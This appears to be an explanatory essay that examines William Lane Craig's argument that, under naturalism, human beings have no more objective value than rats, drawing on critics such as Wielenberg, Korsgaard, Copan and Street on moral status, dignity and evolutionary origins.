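# William Lane Craig's argument that naturalism leaves human beings no more valuable than other animals

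## Craig's argument and its background

William Lane Craig is an American philosopher and Christian apologist, now emeritus research professor of philosophy at Biola University's Talbot School of Theology. He argues that if nature is all there is, human beings are accidental products of evolution and nothing makes them objectively more valuable than rats. This claim is part of a larger argument that Craig has presented to university audiences since at least 1991 and considers the most persuasive argument for God's existence.

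Craig contrasts theism with naturalism. Theism is the view that there is one all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good creator. Naturalism is the view that only the natural world exists, with no God, no souls and nothing else supernatural. Plantinga, in *An Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, calls it "the theistic picture minus God". Craig often uses "atheism" and "naturalism" interchangeably, but a person can deny that God exists and still believe in things that no science describes.

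### The moral argument

Craig, in *Can We Be Good Without God?*, a lecture he gave in Washington in 2008, set the argument out in three lines:

1. If there is no God, there are no objective moral values.
2. There are objective moral values.
3. Therefore, God exists.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. Craig says he came upon it by accident. He used to give an entirely negative campus talk, arguing that without God, life has no ultimate meaning, value or purpose. Students protested that some things really are wrong. He noticed that their objection gave him line 2 without refuting his talk. He told the story again in Biola University's *The Moral Argument for God*, a July 2026 interview, where he worded both premises in terms of "moral values and duties".

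By "objective" Craig means independent of human opinion. His standard example is the Holocaust, which he says would still have been evil if the Nazis had won the war and brainwashed or killed everyone who disagreed with them. He specifies human opinion because he holds that God's own nature is the good and that God's commands make up our duties, so defining "objective" as independent of every mind would create a problem for his own theory of duty. He also distinguishes "objective" from "absolute". In *Bart Ehrman's Moral Chaos* (2026), an episode of his podcast, Craig pointed out that killing is evil when a gunman shoots schoolchildren and good when a policeman kills the gunman to stop him. Whether killing is good or evil depends on the situation, but in each situation there is a fact about which it is.

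Value, which concerns good and evil, also differs from duty, which concerns right and wrong. In *Can We Be Good Without God?*, a later London lecture with the same title as the Washington one, Craig observed that it would be good for you to become a doctor, but that you have no obligation to, since it would also be good to become a firefighter or a farmer and you can't do them all. Craig (1997) had been looser about this distinction in *The Indispensability of Theological Meta-Ethical Foundations for Morality*, explaining objective moral values as a matter of something's being "right or wrong" whatever anybody believes. The worth of human beings is a question of value, separate from the question of what people must or must not do to one another or to a rat.

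Craig spends little effort on line 2, because the atheist philosophers he debates almost never deny it. He focuses on line 1, and his defense of it raises the question of human worth. In the 1997 paper he asks what foundation moral values could have without God, then immediately narrows the question to "what is the basis for the value of human beings?" He doesn't explain why he narrows it. One plausible reason is that the evils he cites are mostly things that people do to people (genocide, rape, the abuse of children), and it is hard to say what is so bad about these acts if people have no worth.

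### The "accidental by-products" passage

This defence centres on a sentence that Craig repeated, with small changes, for two decades. He was already using it in February 1991, when he debated God, morality and evil with the atheist philosopher Kai Nielsen at the University of Western Ontario (Craig and Nielsen 1991, *The Craig-Nielsen Debate*). Craig asked Nielsen what makes human beings special if there is no God. On that view, he said, they are "just accidental by-products of nature", recently evolved on an "infinitesimal speck of dust", lost in "a hostile and mindless universe" and "doomed to perish individually and collectively in a relatively short time". In his closing statement he called them "complex, evolutionary vomit".

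Craig uses much of the same vocabulary for a different purpose in the 1994 edition of his book *Reasonable Faith*. In its second chapter, *The Absurdity of Life Without God*, reproduced on the Christian website bethinking, modern man asks who he is and is told, in part, that he is "the accidental by-product of nature". Without God, Craig writes, man is "a lump of slime that evolved into rationality", and his life is "not qualitatively different from that of a dog". Craig also quotes the philosopher W. E. Hocking on human life "in the heart of a silent and mindless universe", which looks like the model for his own phrase. He wants the chapter to make the unbeliever feel a need for Christianity, and he states plainly that it does not show Christianity to be true.

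In November of the same year, Craig debated Tooley at the University of Colorado (*Does God Exist?*, Craig and Tooley 1994). Craig used the sentence to support line 1, as he had against Nielsen.

The 1997 paper has the fullest version of the argument. After the familiar sentence, Craig adds a paragraph on "the objective worthlessness of human beings" under naturalism and gives two further grounds for it, materialism and determinism. He had raised both against Nielsen, but here he spells them out. He also introduces the comparison with rats, writing that on a materialist view of man we have no reason to consider human beings "objectively more valuable than rats".

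Craig repeated the sentence in 2004 in *God? A Debate Between a Christian and an Atheist*, which he wrote with the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. Wielenberg (2009) quotes it in *In Defense of Non-Natural, Non-Theistic Moral Realism* to attack it. The 2004 wording is almost the same as in the 1997 paper. Craig's example of an act that evolution has merely made taboo is rape, as in the Tooley debate, rather than incest, as in the 1997 paper.

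The third edition of *Reasonable Faith* came out in 2008, in the same week as the Washington lecture. In the lecture, Craig changed the "hostile" universe to an "indifferent" one, then quoted the biologist Richard Dawkins as saying that there is at bottom "no evil, no good". He left materialism and determinism out of his prepared remarks, but I wouldn't make much of the omission, because he told his audience that he had time only for the high points and referred them to the book for the detailed defence.

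Craig changed the argument more in his 2011 debate with the atheist writer Sam Harris at Notre Dame, *Is the Foundation of Morality Natural or Supernatural?* Harris had proposed to define "good" as whatever supports the well-being of conscious creatures. Craig therefore moved the comparison from the worth of human beings to the goodness of their well-being, and said that on atheism he could see no more reason to call it objectively good than "insect well-being or rat well-being or hyena well-being". He also used determinism again, this time to argue against duty. Craig argued that because Harris denies free will, and nobody can have a duty to do what he cannot do, nobody has any duties on Harris's view. In the later London lecture, Craig again gives determinism as a reason for "objective worthlessness", and leaves out the sentence about rats. I find no steady development across these versions.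 Craig seems instead to rearrange a stock of material to suit the opponent and the time available.

Craig's 2026 work does not change line 1. In *Systematic Philosophical Theology, Volume 2b*, he treats the moral argument as one of six arguments for God's existence. *Reasonable Moral Faith* (Baggett and Craig, 2026) is devoted to it. According to its publisher's catalogue (Baker Academic, 2026), the case there draws on objective values, authoritative duties, moral knowledge and "Kantian moral faith", so it relies on more besides human worth than Craig's case did in 1997. On the podcast that April, Craig still held that without God moral values are "just sociobiological spinoffs". In the July interview about the new book, he restated the argument without mentioning the speck of dust or the rats.

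### The reasoning in steps

The following considerations all appear in Craig's 1997 paper. This report adds the numbering and supplies the assumptions that connect each fact to a conclusion about worth, which Craig mostly leaves unstated.

1. If naturalism is true, nobody intended human beings to exist. Evolution produced them as it produced every other species, and in that sense they are an accident. Craig assumes that such an origin leaves them without special worth.
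2. They are also small and short-lived. They appeared late, on a speck of dust; each of them dies, and the species will die out. In the 1994 chapter Craig infers from this shared end that mankind is "no more significant than a swarm of mosquitos or a barnyard of pigs".
3. They are material through and through. Without a soul or an immaterial mind, man is "not qualitatively different from other animal species", and Craig assumes that only a difference in kind could support a difference in worth. (Nielsen, in *The Craig-Nielsen Debate*, replied that a material animal can still have capacities that no other animal has.)
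4. If there is no mind distinct from the brain, then sensory input and genes determine everything a person thinks and does. Nobody chooses freely, so no choice has moral significance. People move as puppets move, and Craig asks what moral value a puppet has.
5. Anyone who still ranks human beings above other animals is guilty of speciesism, an unjustified bias in favour of one's own species.

Craig concludes that, if naturalism is true, human beings are not objectively valuable or special.

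Step 4 depends on step 3, and the link between them is weak. A wholly physical brain could obey laws that leave some events to chance. Many philosophers are also compatibilists, who hold that a person can act freely even if earlier causes settled what he would do. Craig knows this, and in 2011 he pointed out that Harris rejects compatibilism too. That made the argument from determinism fair to use against Harris, but not against every naturalist. Step 5 adds no evidence, since a preference is a bias only if nothing justifies it.

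### Three conclusions

Craig draws three different conclusions from these considerations and passes from one to another without notice.

Sometimes Craig concludes that without God, human beings have no objective value at all. He writes in the 1994 chapter, "If God does not exist, then nobody has any value". Against Nielsen, he said that if morality is only a product of evolution, human beings "would have no intrinsic moral value". He added in a rebuttal that one cannot consistently hold that they keep objective moral value without God.

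At other times Craig concludes that human beings have no more value than other animals. He makes this comparative claim when he discusses the mosquitoes and the pigs, and more or less makes it when he says in the same chapter that man is "not qualitatively different from a rat". He gives this as the reason why, without God, nobody could object to treating people like the rats in a behaviourist's maze.

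Sometimes Craig concludes only that we have no reason to think human beings more valuable than other animals. Read closely, the 1997 sentence about rats is a claim about reasons, though it sounds like a claim of equality. In much of what he said in 2011, he likewise puts "why think" or "hard to see any reason to think" before the claim.

The claim that human beings have no objective value is stronger than the claim that they have no more of it than rats. The first implies the second, unless rats have negative value, but not vice versa. Suppose that God does not exist and that a human being and a rat have equally great objective worth. Then human beings are no more valuable than rats, but line 1 of the moral argument is false, because objective moral value exists without God. An atheist who thinks that suffering is objectively bad, and equally so in every creature that suffers, holds something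 close to this position, and Craig's comparison with rats gives him no reason to abandon it.

The conclusion about reasons is weaker still, because lacking a reason to think that humans are more valuable than rats is not itself a reason to think that they aren't. It works better as a challenge for people who reject God but believe in special human worth to explain what that worth rests on.

Line 1 requires the first conclusion and, strictly, more than that, since something other than human beings might have objective value. Most of the five steps don't support so strong a claim. Steps 3 and 5 compare human beings with other animals and show at most that the two are equal. Step 4 is meant to show more, but it concerns choice. If it succeeds, it shows that what people do has no moral significance, but it leaves open whether their pain matters.

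Craig has at times hedged the strong claim. In 1997 he wrote that without God morality "is just a human convention", but in London he called it "plausibly just a human convention". On the podcast in 2026 he again made the claim without the hedge.

### What Craig does not claim

Craig opens the 1997 paper by granting that unbelievers often lead good lives, which sometimes put those of Christians to shame. He also grants that they can recognise moral truths. He says, for example, that nobody has to believe in God to see that we should love our children.

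Opponents have mistaken Craig's argument for a claim that people must believe in God to behave morally. In the Washington lecture, Craig described a debate with the humanist philosopher Paul Kurtz, who asked how millions of unbelievers could behave morally if God were essential. Craig answered that the example shows only that *belief* in God is unnecessary for a moral life. His question is whether objective moral values would exist if God did not.

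Craig's remaining concession is that an atheist can work out a system of ethics that theists would largely accept, *if* he "grants that human beings do have objective value". Craig thinks the atheist has no right to that assumption. Once it is granted, the rest of ethics can follow much as it does for a theist, which is another sign of how much of line 1 rests on human worth.

Craig argues that human beings would be no more valuable than other animals if naturalism were true, but he believes that naturalism is false and that human beings do have worth. He also doesn't think that an evolutionary history of our moral beliefs shows them to be mistaken. He calls that inference a genetic fallacy, the error of rejecting a view because of how people came to hold it, and says that we may have discovered moral values gradually, as we discovered the physical world.

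### Atheism and naturalism

Line 1 is about what follows if God does not exist, so it has to hold for every kind of atheist. But several of the reasons given for it apply only to naturalists. Craig says that naturalists are "typically" materialists, and an atheist who believed in immaterial minds could reject steps 3 and 4.

In the Washington lecture Craig deals with the two groups separately. He calls naturalism the most popular form of atheism and defines it narrowly, as the view that nothing exists except what our best scientific theories postulate. He argues that science is morally neutral, so on this view there are no moral values. If the definition is right, the conclusion follows without any mention of dust or early death. He then turns to the atheist who "is willing to go beyond the bounds of science", and against this person he argues that human beings are accidental by-products.

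Wielenberg is such an atheist, or at least defends a view that such an atheist can hold. He thinks there are objective ethical facts that are neither natural facts nor facts about God, for instance that pain is bad in itself. Some of them, he thinks, are necessary truths with no further explanation. He calls this position non-naturalism and notes that it is compatible with both theism and atheism. It fits none of the three positions that Craig, borrowing from Kurtz, distinguishes in his London lecture: theism, which grounds moral values in God; humanism, which grounds them in human beings; and nihilism, which holds that they have no ground and are therefore illusory. Wielenberg holds that basic ethical facts have no ground outside themselves, but he denies that this makes them illusory.

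Other critics stay within naturalism. In *Objectively Wrong!*, Fernández Gel (2026) argues from an Aristotelian view of morality that objective values and duties do not in principle depend on God, and he considers how an Aristotelian naturalist could answer the theist's best reply. To respond to him, Craig would have to defend his assumption in the Washington lecture that nature is morally neutral.

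In the Biola University interview, Craig gave three reasons for rejecting what he calls non-theistic moral Platonism, the view that moral values exist as abstract objects without God. He said he understands what it is for a person to be loyal, but not what it would be for loyalty just to exist. He sees nothing in a realm of such objects that would oblige anyone to follow its virtues rather than its vices. And he finds it an amazing coincidence that blind evolution should have produced a creature attuned to moral facts that have no effect on the natural world. These objections concern what moral facts are, how they bind us and how we could know them. They do not depend on how small human beings are or how soon they die. A non-naturalist can accept everything Craig says on those two points and still ask why a moral fact about human beings should depend on either.

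## What "special value" means

Craig's comparison with rats leaves open how much more a human being is supposed to be worth than a rat. Someone who ranks human beings far above rats could think either that enough rats would together be worth more than one human being or that no number of rats would be.

### Moral status

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that one can wrong it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, an animal has moral status if there is some moral reason to avoid its suffering for its own sake, whatever the consequences for other beings. A fingernail has no moral status. Craig's strongest conclusion is that nobody has any value without God. If he is right, then under naturalism a human being has no more moral status than a fingernail. His comparison of humans with rats concerns *how much* moral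 status a being has.

Philosophers who think that moral status comes in degrees call the highest degree full moral status. They think it involves, above all, a very strong presumption against killing, hurting or experimenting on a being that has it, even to benefit others or achieve something as valuable as world peace. It would ordinarily be wrong to kill one such being to save several. Some of these philosophers think there is also a strong reason to treat such beings fairly and a strong reason to help them, though other considerations override the reason to help more easily than the presumption against harm.

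The philosopher Dick Timmer describes two ways one being can have a lower status than another. The reasons against harming it can be weaker, as when there is a strong reason not to kill a dog but only a weak one not to kill a fish. Or fewer of its interests can count, as when it is wrong to cause a chicken pain but not wrong to kill it.

Special value is the greater moral worth that people commonly think human beings have compared with other animals. The Yale philosopher Shelly Kagan defends a version of this idea in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*. He thinks animals have moral standing but a lower status than people. He also ranks some animals above others in the lectures behind this view, according to the summary on the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *2016 Lectures* page.

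Other reasons for favoring human beings are easily mistaken for a difference in status. The philosophers Peter Singer and Jeff McMahan both hold, on different grounds, that death is a much smaller misfortune for most animals than for an ordinary adult human being. If they are right, you should save a drowning woman before a drowning rabbit even if the two have the same status, because she has more to lose. (McMahan also thinks that their status differs, but for other reasons.) Christine Korsgaard similarly argues, in *Animal Selves and the Good*, that things can be better or worse for an animal with a more unified self, and that this may explain why we prefer people in such cases "without invoking the absurd idea that some animals are more important than others".

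A better test compares equal harms. Suppose a woman and a dog feel equally intense pain for the same length of time. On Kagan's view, the woman's pain is worse because of who she is. Unitarians hold that the same interest counts equally whoever has it, and the review essay *All Animals Are Equal, But Some More Than Others?* (2020) defends this view against Kagan's.

### Dignity and good character

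Dignity is a worth that is equal in all who have it, that they cannot lose, and that nobody may trade against other goods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity*, the word had no settled use for the unearned worth of all persons until about 1830–1850. Before then it mostly meant high rank, and it can still mean a composed bearing or a person's integrity. By 1948 the modern sense was familiar enough for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to open with the "inherent dignity" and "equal and inalienable rights" of everyone. Copan (2008), in *God, Naturalism, and the Foundations of Morality*, quotes those words and argues, much as Craig does, that only God can ground such dignity and rights.

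The ban on trading is most closely associated with Immanuel Kant, who contrasted dignity with price. He held that a thing with a price can be replaced by something of equal worth, but that a person has dignity and so has no equivalent.

A person's dignity does not depend on being morally good. Korsgaard, in *Two Distinctions in Goodness* (1983, reprinted 1996), separates the moral worth of characters and actions from the goodness of things like objects, purposes and lives. Kant held that only a good will is good without qualification, but that rational beings who lack one still have dignity. A cruel prison guard deserves no esteem for his character, and a court may lock him up, but if he has dignity, nobody may torture him for fun. For the same reason, human beings could have special value even though they commit genocide and rats do not.

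### Craig's two distinctions

Craig explained the value he has in mind most clearly in October 2020, in reply to an Australian humanist named David. David saw a contradiction in the Christian claim that human beings have intrinsic value because God gave it to them. David argued that intrinsic value comes only from the thing itself, so if human value comes from God, it is at best "derivative or extrinsic", like the value of a work of art.

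Craig (2020), in *Secular Humanism Once More*, replied that David had confused two distinctions. In Craig's usage, we value something intrinsically if we value it as an end in itself, and extrinsically if we value it as a means, like a hammer. Separately, a thing's value is derivative if it is grounded in something else, and non-derivative, or "inherent", if it is not. So if human value comes from God, Craig says it is derivative but not extrinsic.

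The word "valued" is a problem in this definition because people can value things wrongly. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, gives the examples of a miser who values money for its own sake and a schemer who values a person only as a tool. If a thing had intrinsic value whenever somebody valued it as an end, the miser's coins would have it. Craig can't accept that, because he tells David in the same reply that valuing a thing does not give it objective value. He needs the version he gives when he restates the definition, that a thing with intrinsic value "should be treated" as an end.

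David had also asked whether the claim that human beings objectively have intrinsic value would be enough to ground morality. Craig correctly answered that making a claim does not make it true, but David may have meant to ask what would follow if the claim were true. Craig had already conceded a good deal on that question in his 1997 paper.

### Whether received value can be value as an end

Korsgaard made nearly the same two distinctions in different words in a 1983 paper. Philosophers usually contrast "intrinsic" with "instrumental" value. Korsgaard argued that this contrast mixes up how we value a thing with where its value comes from.

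| Question | Craig's terms | Korsgaard's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Is the thing an end or a means? | intrinsic or extrinsic | final or instrumental |
| Does it have its value in itself or from another source? | non-derivative (inherent) or derivative | intrinsic or extrinsic |

In Korsgaard's terms, David is right that value received from God is extrinsic. Craig is also right that such value need not be merely instrumental, so to that extent they disagree only about terminology.

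Michael Pakaluk (2007), in *Distinguished Distinctions*, suspects a mistake in Korsgaard's account, because she defines one contrast by how people value things and the other by how things have value. Reading "valued" as "correctly valued" fixes this, as it does for Craig. It is harder to say whether anything can get its value from elsewhere and still be correctly valued as an end.

Korsgaard thought that we can value something for its own sake even when its value depends on other things. One of her examples was a mink coat. People who want one would not swap it for a plastic parka that kept them warmer, so they do not want it merely as a means. Yet its value depends on the climate, the economy and what furs symbolise. Kagan's example is the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. He suggests that we could reasonably value the pen for its own sake because of what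 it was used to do.

Miles Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, argues that these examples fail. Kagan holds that the pen is valuable as an end because it was useful. But it was useful only because what it brought about was valuable, so its value depends on the value of something else. Tucker thinks that value as an end cannot depend on other value in this way, since it is where explanations of value stop. Health may be good because it leads to happiness, but happiness is not good because of some further thing. He concludes that the pen instead has sentimental value, which exists only for people with certain feelings about Lincoln.

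Tucker does not discuss God, but his argument carries over. If human beings have worth because God has worth, their worth is derivative, and on Tucker's account derivative worth cannot be worth as an end. Craig can't answer this by pointing out that human beings are not means, like hammers, because his choice between end and means leaves out other ways of being valuable. In one of Langton's examples, a man named Rudolph values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage, not for itself or for anything useful it does. A believer could likewise value human beings for the sake of the God who made them.

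Craig's best reply is that a thing's value can depend on something else without being derived from that other thing's value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* allows that a thing might be valuable in its own right because of its relation to something else, whatever the value of that other thing. Tucker admits it is unclear how his argument would apply to a forest that is valuable because no human has touched it.

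Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, draw a comparison with chess. A move is legal or illegal because of features of the move and the position, but those features count only because of human conventions. Similarly, a human being might have worth because of her own features, such as her ability to reason, while God made those features count. Her worth would then depend on God without being a share of God's worth.

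So David was wrong to find a contradiction, but Craig has not shown that his two labels are compatible. He describes human value as grounded in "God or the Good", which sounds more like borrowed value than like the chess case. Anyone defending that description would have to explain how God confers worth. A naturalist can use the same distinction, for instance by saying that people are valuable as ends even though their worth depends on their relations to one another.

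### One human being and eleven dogs

Suppose two boats are sinking, one carrying a human being and the other carrying dogs, and you can save only the boat with the higher total value. If the human being counts for 100 and each dog for 10, eleven dogs total 110, so you should save the dogs. If the human being counts for 10,000, it takes 1,001 dogs. Enough dogs will always have a higher total than the human being, as long as the human being's value is finite and each dog counts for a fixed amount above zero.

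If human beings have dignity, no number of dogs is worth as much as one person. Making human worth infinite would give this result, but in ordinary arithmetic it would also make two people worth no more than one, so you would have no reason to prefer a boat with five people to a boat with one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intrinsic value raises a related problem for reading Kant this way. Any world with a rational being would have infinite value, so ours would be the best possible world, which Kant denied. According to the entry, it is better to take Kant as asking how we ought to behave toward rational beings. For the boats, one suitable rule is to compare the human lives first and count dogs only to break a tie, so that five people outweigh one and no number of dogs outweighs a person.

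Dignity matters even more for what we may do *to* people. Suppose an overloaded boat will stay afloat only if you throw a man overboard. If only total value mattered, you should throw him over to save eleven dogs, or to save two other people, who together count for 200. If he has dignity, you may not throw him over in either case, although you may still steer a rescue boat toward two people instead of one.

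Wilks and Caviola (2021) put dilemmas like this to 622 people, adults and children aged five to nine, in two studies. According to Faunalytics' *When Do 100 Dogs Equal One Human?*, the first study used two sinking boats that held one, two, ten or a hundred humans, dogs or pigs. Almost all the adults chose to save one human being over even 100 dogs. The children often preferred to save several dogs over one human being, and many valued a dog's life as much as a person's. The adults' answers are consistent with a belief in dignity, but they are equally consistent with a belief that one person is worth 500 dogs, because no dilemma involved more than 100. The answers also show only what people believe about human worth, and those beliefs may be false.

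Special value and dignity need different grounds. If human beings have more of something than dogs do, such as foresight or emotional richness, that might be enough to justify valuing one person as much as ten dogs. But it would not explain why no number of dogs is worth as much as a person, or why a person with little foresight has the same dignity as a person with a lot.

Human beings could also have dignity without having special value. The philosopher Tom Regan recognised only one moral status, with the same protections for all who have it, and he extended it to many animals. If he was right, human beings have something like dignity without being special. McMahan describes a two-level view that combines the two claims. On this view, when interests conflict, we should treat beings of lower status in whatever way is best overall, but beings of full status are protected against being killed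 even when killing them would be best overall.

### Four requirements

Craig's sentence about rats concerns only whether human beings are objectively more valuable than other animals. The Declaration of 1948 and Copan also speak of dignity. An account of human worth that supported all of this would have to meet four requirements:

1. Human worth is greater than the worth of other animals.
2. It is equal among human beings.
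3. Nobody can lose it.
4. It is objective.

Unitarians deny that human beings have greater worth than other animals, and so do Regan and Korsgaard. They can still hold that human beings matter a great deal, and most of them think we underrate other animals.

Richard Arneson has pressed the case against equal moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral status links him with the scalar view, on which a being with more of the relevant capacity has a higher status. The usual reply is that every being above a certain threshold has the same status. But most of the properties that philosophers propose come in degrees, so, according to *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, a theory has to justify both which property counts and how much of it is enough. This makes it hard to use the same property to explain why people have greater worth than other animals and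 why they are equal to each other. The more a theory relies on intelligence to rank people above dogs, the harder it is to explain why differences in intelligence don't affect people's status.

If full moral status depends only on the abilities a being has now, people can lose it, for example through brain damage, and infants do not yet have it. Michael Tooley, whom Craig debated in 1994, suggested one such ability in 1972, the awareness of oneself as a continuing subject of mental states.

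Objectivity has the most varied opponents. Emotivists such as A. J. Ayer hold that calling something good expresses a feeling rather than stating a fact. Korsgaard has come to think that human beings confer value even on themselves. Langton replies that such value could be intrinsic, because it involves nothing outside the person, and still be subjective. Her test of objectivity, taken from Plato's *Euthyphro*, requires that value not depend on anyone's attitudes, including God's. Craig requires only that it not depend on human opinion, and Langton grants that many people would find that objective enough.

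Langton illustrates why this matters with the case of Maria von Herbert, a reader of Kant who wrote to him in 1791 after a love affair ended. In a second letter she told him that she found herself almost "superfluous, unnecessary". Korsgaard could say that anyone who makes choices, as Maria did in writing to Kant, implicitly values herself. But if human worth is objective, Maria's worth did not depend on whether she or anyone else valued her.

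## Whether an unplanned origin lowers worth

Craig's first step runs from the claim that nobody intended human beings to exist to the conclusion that they have no special worth.

### Two senses of "accidental"

A thing can be accidental because nobody intended it or because it came about at random. A footpath worn across a field is accidental only in the first sense. Nobody planned it, but it runs where it does because people take the shortest way to the gate. A lottery draw is accidental in the second sense, though its organisers intend it to be random.

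Wielenberg grants that if atheism is true, human beings are accidental, but only in the sense that nobody designed them. In a footnote citing the biologist Ernst Mayr's *What Evolution Is*, he adds that evolution combines chance with necessity. Mutations arise by chance, but whether a mutation spreads depends largely on how much it helps its bearers survive and reproduce. Theism is also compatible with chance. Copan allows that God could have started an evolutionary process, and a God who did that might have left parts of it to chance.

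Craig introduced the second sense in the 2008 edition of *Reasonable Faith*. In a passage that Fernández Gel quotes, he says that if someone rewound the film of evolutionary history and shot it anew, very different creatures with very different values might well evolve. The philosopher Mark Linville makes a similar point. According to *Mark Linville’s Argument from Evolutionary Naturalism, Part IV*, a summary of his work on the Christian website Moral Apologetics, he draws on the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's claim that a second run would be very unlikely to produce *Homo sapiens*.

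Biologists disagree about how closely evolution would repeat itself if it started over, but human worth doesn't seem to depend on who is right. If every rerun produced crabs and only one in a million produced people, that would not make crabs worth more than people. And if every rerun produced people, they would be inevitable but still unintended, so Craig could raise the same objection to their origin.

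### Four cases

A couple might plan one daughter and conceive another when their contraception fails. Nobody thinks the second daughter is worth less, or that a doctor with only one dose of medicine should ask which girl the parents planned. So a person's worth doesn't depend on whether her parents intended her. Craig can reply that God intended both girls, so the case doesn't show what a person would be worth if nobody, including God, had intended her.

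In a familiar thought experiment, lightning strikes a pond and, without anyone intending it, rearranges the matter in it into an exact physical duplicate of a woman walking past. The duplicate climbs out, cold and frightened, and asks for help. It seems just as wrong to torture her as to torture the original. Someone might object that the duplicate has no soul, but then she would have less worth because she lacked a soul, not because her origin was unplanned.

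Supervenience is the principle that two things alike in all non-moral respects must be alike in moral respects. It doesn't settle this case, because the two women have different histories, and history makes some moral difference. The duplicate never made the original's marriage vows, and she doesn't deserve punishment for the original's crimes. But torturing her seems to be wrong because of what the torture would do to her now.

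A thing's origin can affect its value. A perfect copy of a Vermeer is worth less than the original, and not only in money, even if nobody can tell the two apart. This is the best example for Craig's case, but the forger planned his picture at least as carefully as Vermeer planned his, so a lack of intention can't be what lowers the copy's value. The original is worth more because Vermeer achieved something in making it that the forger did not, and we don't ordinarily value a person as somebody else's achievement. If human beings did have worth as the work of a great artist, rats would have it too, since Craig believes God made them as well.

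Being intended isn't enough to give a creature worth, either. A powerful creator might design a species of thinking, talking creatures in order to eat them. Even if he planned everything about them, his plan wouldn't give anyone permission to eat them. Craig would say that a perfectly good God would never create people for such a purpose. The obvious explanation is that creatures who can think and suffer deserve better because of what they are like, whatever their maker wanted. A theist could say instead that the purpose would conflict with God's loving nature, but he would then have to say whether God loves people because they have worth or they have worth because God loves them.

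An essay in The New Atlantis quotes the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad as saying in 1944 that he was "unable to see" how the theory of evolution could help to settle what is intrinsically good or bad. The essay places him with Henry Sidgwick and G. E. Moore in a line of philosophers who resisted deriving ethics from evolution. If they were right, an evolutionary origin neither raises nor lowers human worth. Craig needs some further principle to get from origin to worth.

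### Copan's principle

Copan argues that "from valuelessness, valuelessness comes," meaning that no number of valueless components can make something valuable. He compares value with consciousness, and cites philosophers who admit they have no idea how physical events in a brain could give rise to experience. Copan thinks a theist doesn't face that problem, because a conscious God was there from the start.

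Replying to an earlier statement of the slogan, Wielenberg called it catchy "but terribly question-begging" and offered his own: "From valuelessness, value sometimes comes." On his view, evolution gave human beings the abilities to reason, suffer, set goals and tell right from wrong, and any being with those abilities necessarily has certain rights. A valueless process can therefore produce a valuable being by producing one with those abilities.

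If Copan means that an effect can never have a kind of value that its cause lacks, theists have reason to doubt the principle. By the same reasoning, a perfectly good creator could not produce a world with anything evil in it. Theists usually explain evil by free choice or in some other way, so they already accept that an effect can differ in value from its cause. The principle also does little to show that human beings have special value. If value comes from value, rats get some from God too, so Copan has to add that only human beings bear God's image.

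Most of what Copan writes supports the weaker claim that theism gives us more reason to expect valuable beings. He proposes that we prefer the theory that leads more naturally to what we want to explain, unifies a wider range of facts, and goes deeper before explanation stops. He thinks theism does better on all three, because we would expect a supremely valuable creator to make valuable creatures.

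Copan may be right that valuable beings would be improbable without God, but something improbable can still be valuable, as a royal flush is in poker. Wielenberg accepts that, without God, it is "in some sense an accident" that we have our moral properties, but he denies that this makes them unreal or unimportant. Copan could argue that the improbability of valuable beings makes their existence evidence for God. But it doesn't show that there would be no objective value at all without God, which is line 1 of Craig's argument.

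Copan also asks why a being that can suffer and reason should have value at all, however it came to exist. Wielenberg thinks that some moral truths need no further explanation, and Copan thinks that God explains them, so their disagreement here is not about origins.

### Small and short-lived

The small size of the earth, which Craig calls a speck of dust, is an odd reason to prefer theism, because the earth would be no larger if God existed, and human beings would have appeared no earlier. If being small and recent made them worthless, they would be worthless on theism too. Craig must think that God gives them a worth that makes their size irrelevant, but then his argument depends entirely on the claim that they lack this worth without God, and the size of the universe adds nothing to it.

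Living on a small planet doesn't make human beings equal in value to rats, either, since both live on the same planet. It is also unclear why size should matter at all. A toothache hurts as much in a large universe as in a small one. If astronomers discovered that the universe was a thousand times smaller than they had thought, nobody would conclude that murder had become worse.

Death is a better candidate because Craig's theism does make a difference here. He believes that people survive death, though belief in one perfectly good creator doesn't strictly imply this. But living longer doesn't by itself give a being greater worth. A giant tortoise can outlive any human being without being more valuable, and a rat wouldn't gain worth just by living forever. An endless life may give a being more to gain or lose, but that doesn't make the being itself count for more.

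In the 1997 paper, Craig argues that if death is final, sacrificing oneself for others is stupid, because life is "too short to jeopardize" for anything but self-interest. His own reasoning therefore assumes that a brief life is worth having. Craig could answer that it is worth having only for the person who lives it, and that this does not amount to objective value. That would be a fair answer, but it would apply equally to an endless life, so the shortness of life would again be irrelevant to the argument.

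Craig's talk of doom also conflates worth with influence. He says that without God, nothing we do can alter how we or the universe will end up. He also says that a mother who runs into a burning house to save her children does nothing more significant than a fighter ant that dies for its anthill. If "significant" means that an act changes how the universe ends, he may be right about both the mother and the ant. But the mother is trying to keep her children from burning, and she can succeed even if everyone involved will be dead in a hundred years.

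### The origin of the belief

Evolution may do more to undermine our belief that human beings are special than to make that belief false. Charles Darwin saw how such an argument might start. In a passage from *The Descent of Man* that Fernández Gel quotes, he imagined people growing up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees. He wrote that unmarried females would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would strive to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

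Darwin was describing what such people would believe is right, which may differ from what would be right. An evolutionary debunking argument tries to use facts about what people would believe to reach a conclusion about what is right, or at least about what we can know of it. The philosopher Sharon Street gave one of the most discussed versions in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), which attacks realism, the view that some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes.

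Street begins with judgments found in nearly every culture: that we have reason to do what helps us survive, that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we should return favours. A creature with the opposite tendencies would run off cliffs and attack its young, and would soon leave no descendants. She thinks selection worked on tendencies simpler than finished moral beliefs, such as a chimpanzee's apparent sense that a favour calls for one in return, and that these tendencies then shaped the judgments people make on reflection. If we had evolved more like lions, she suggests, males might often feel that they had to kill another male's offspring, and females might not hold it against them. Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative and says her conclusion depends on their rough outline being correct.

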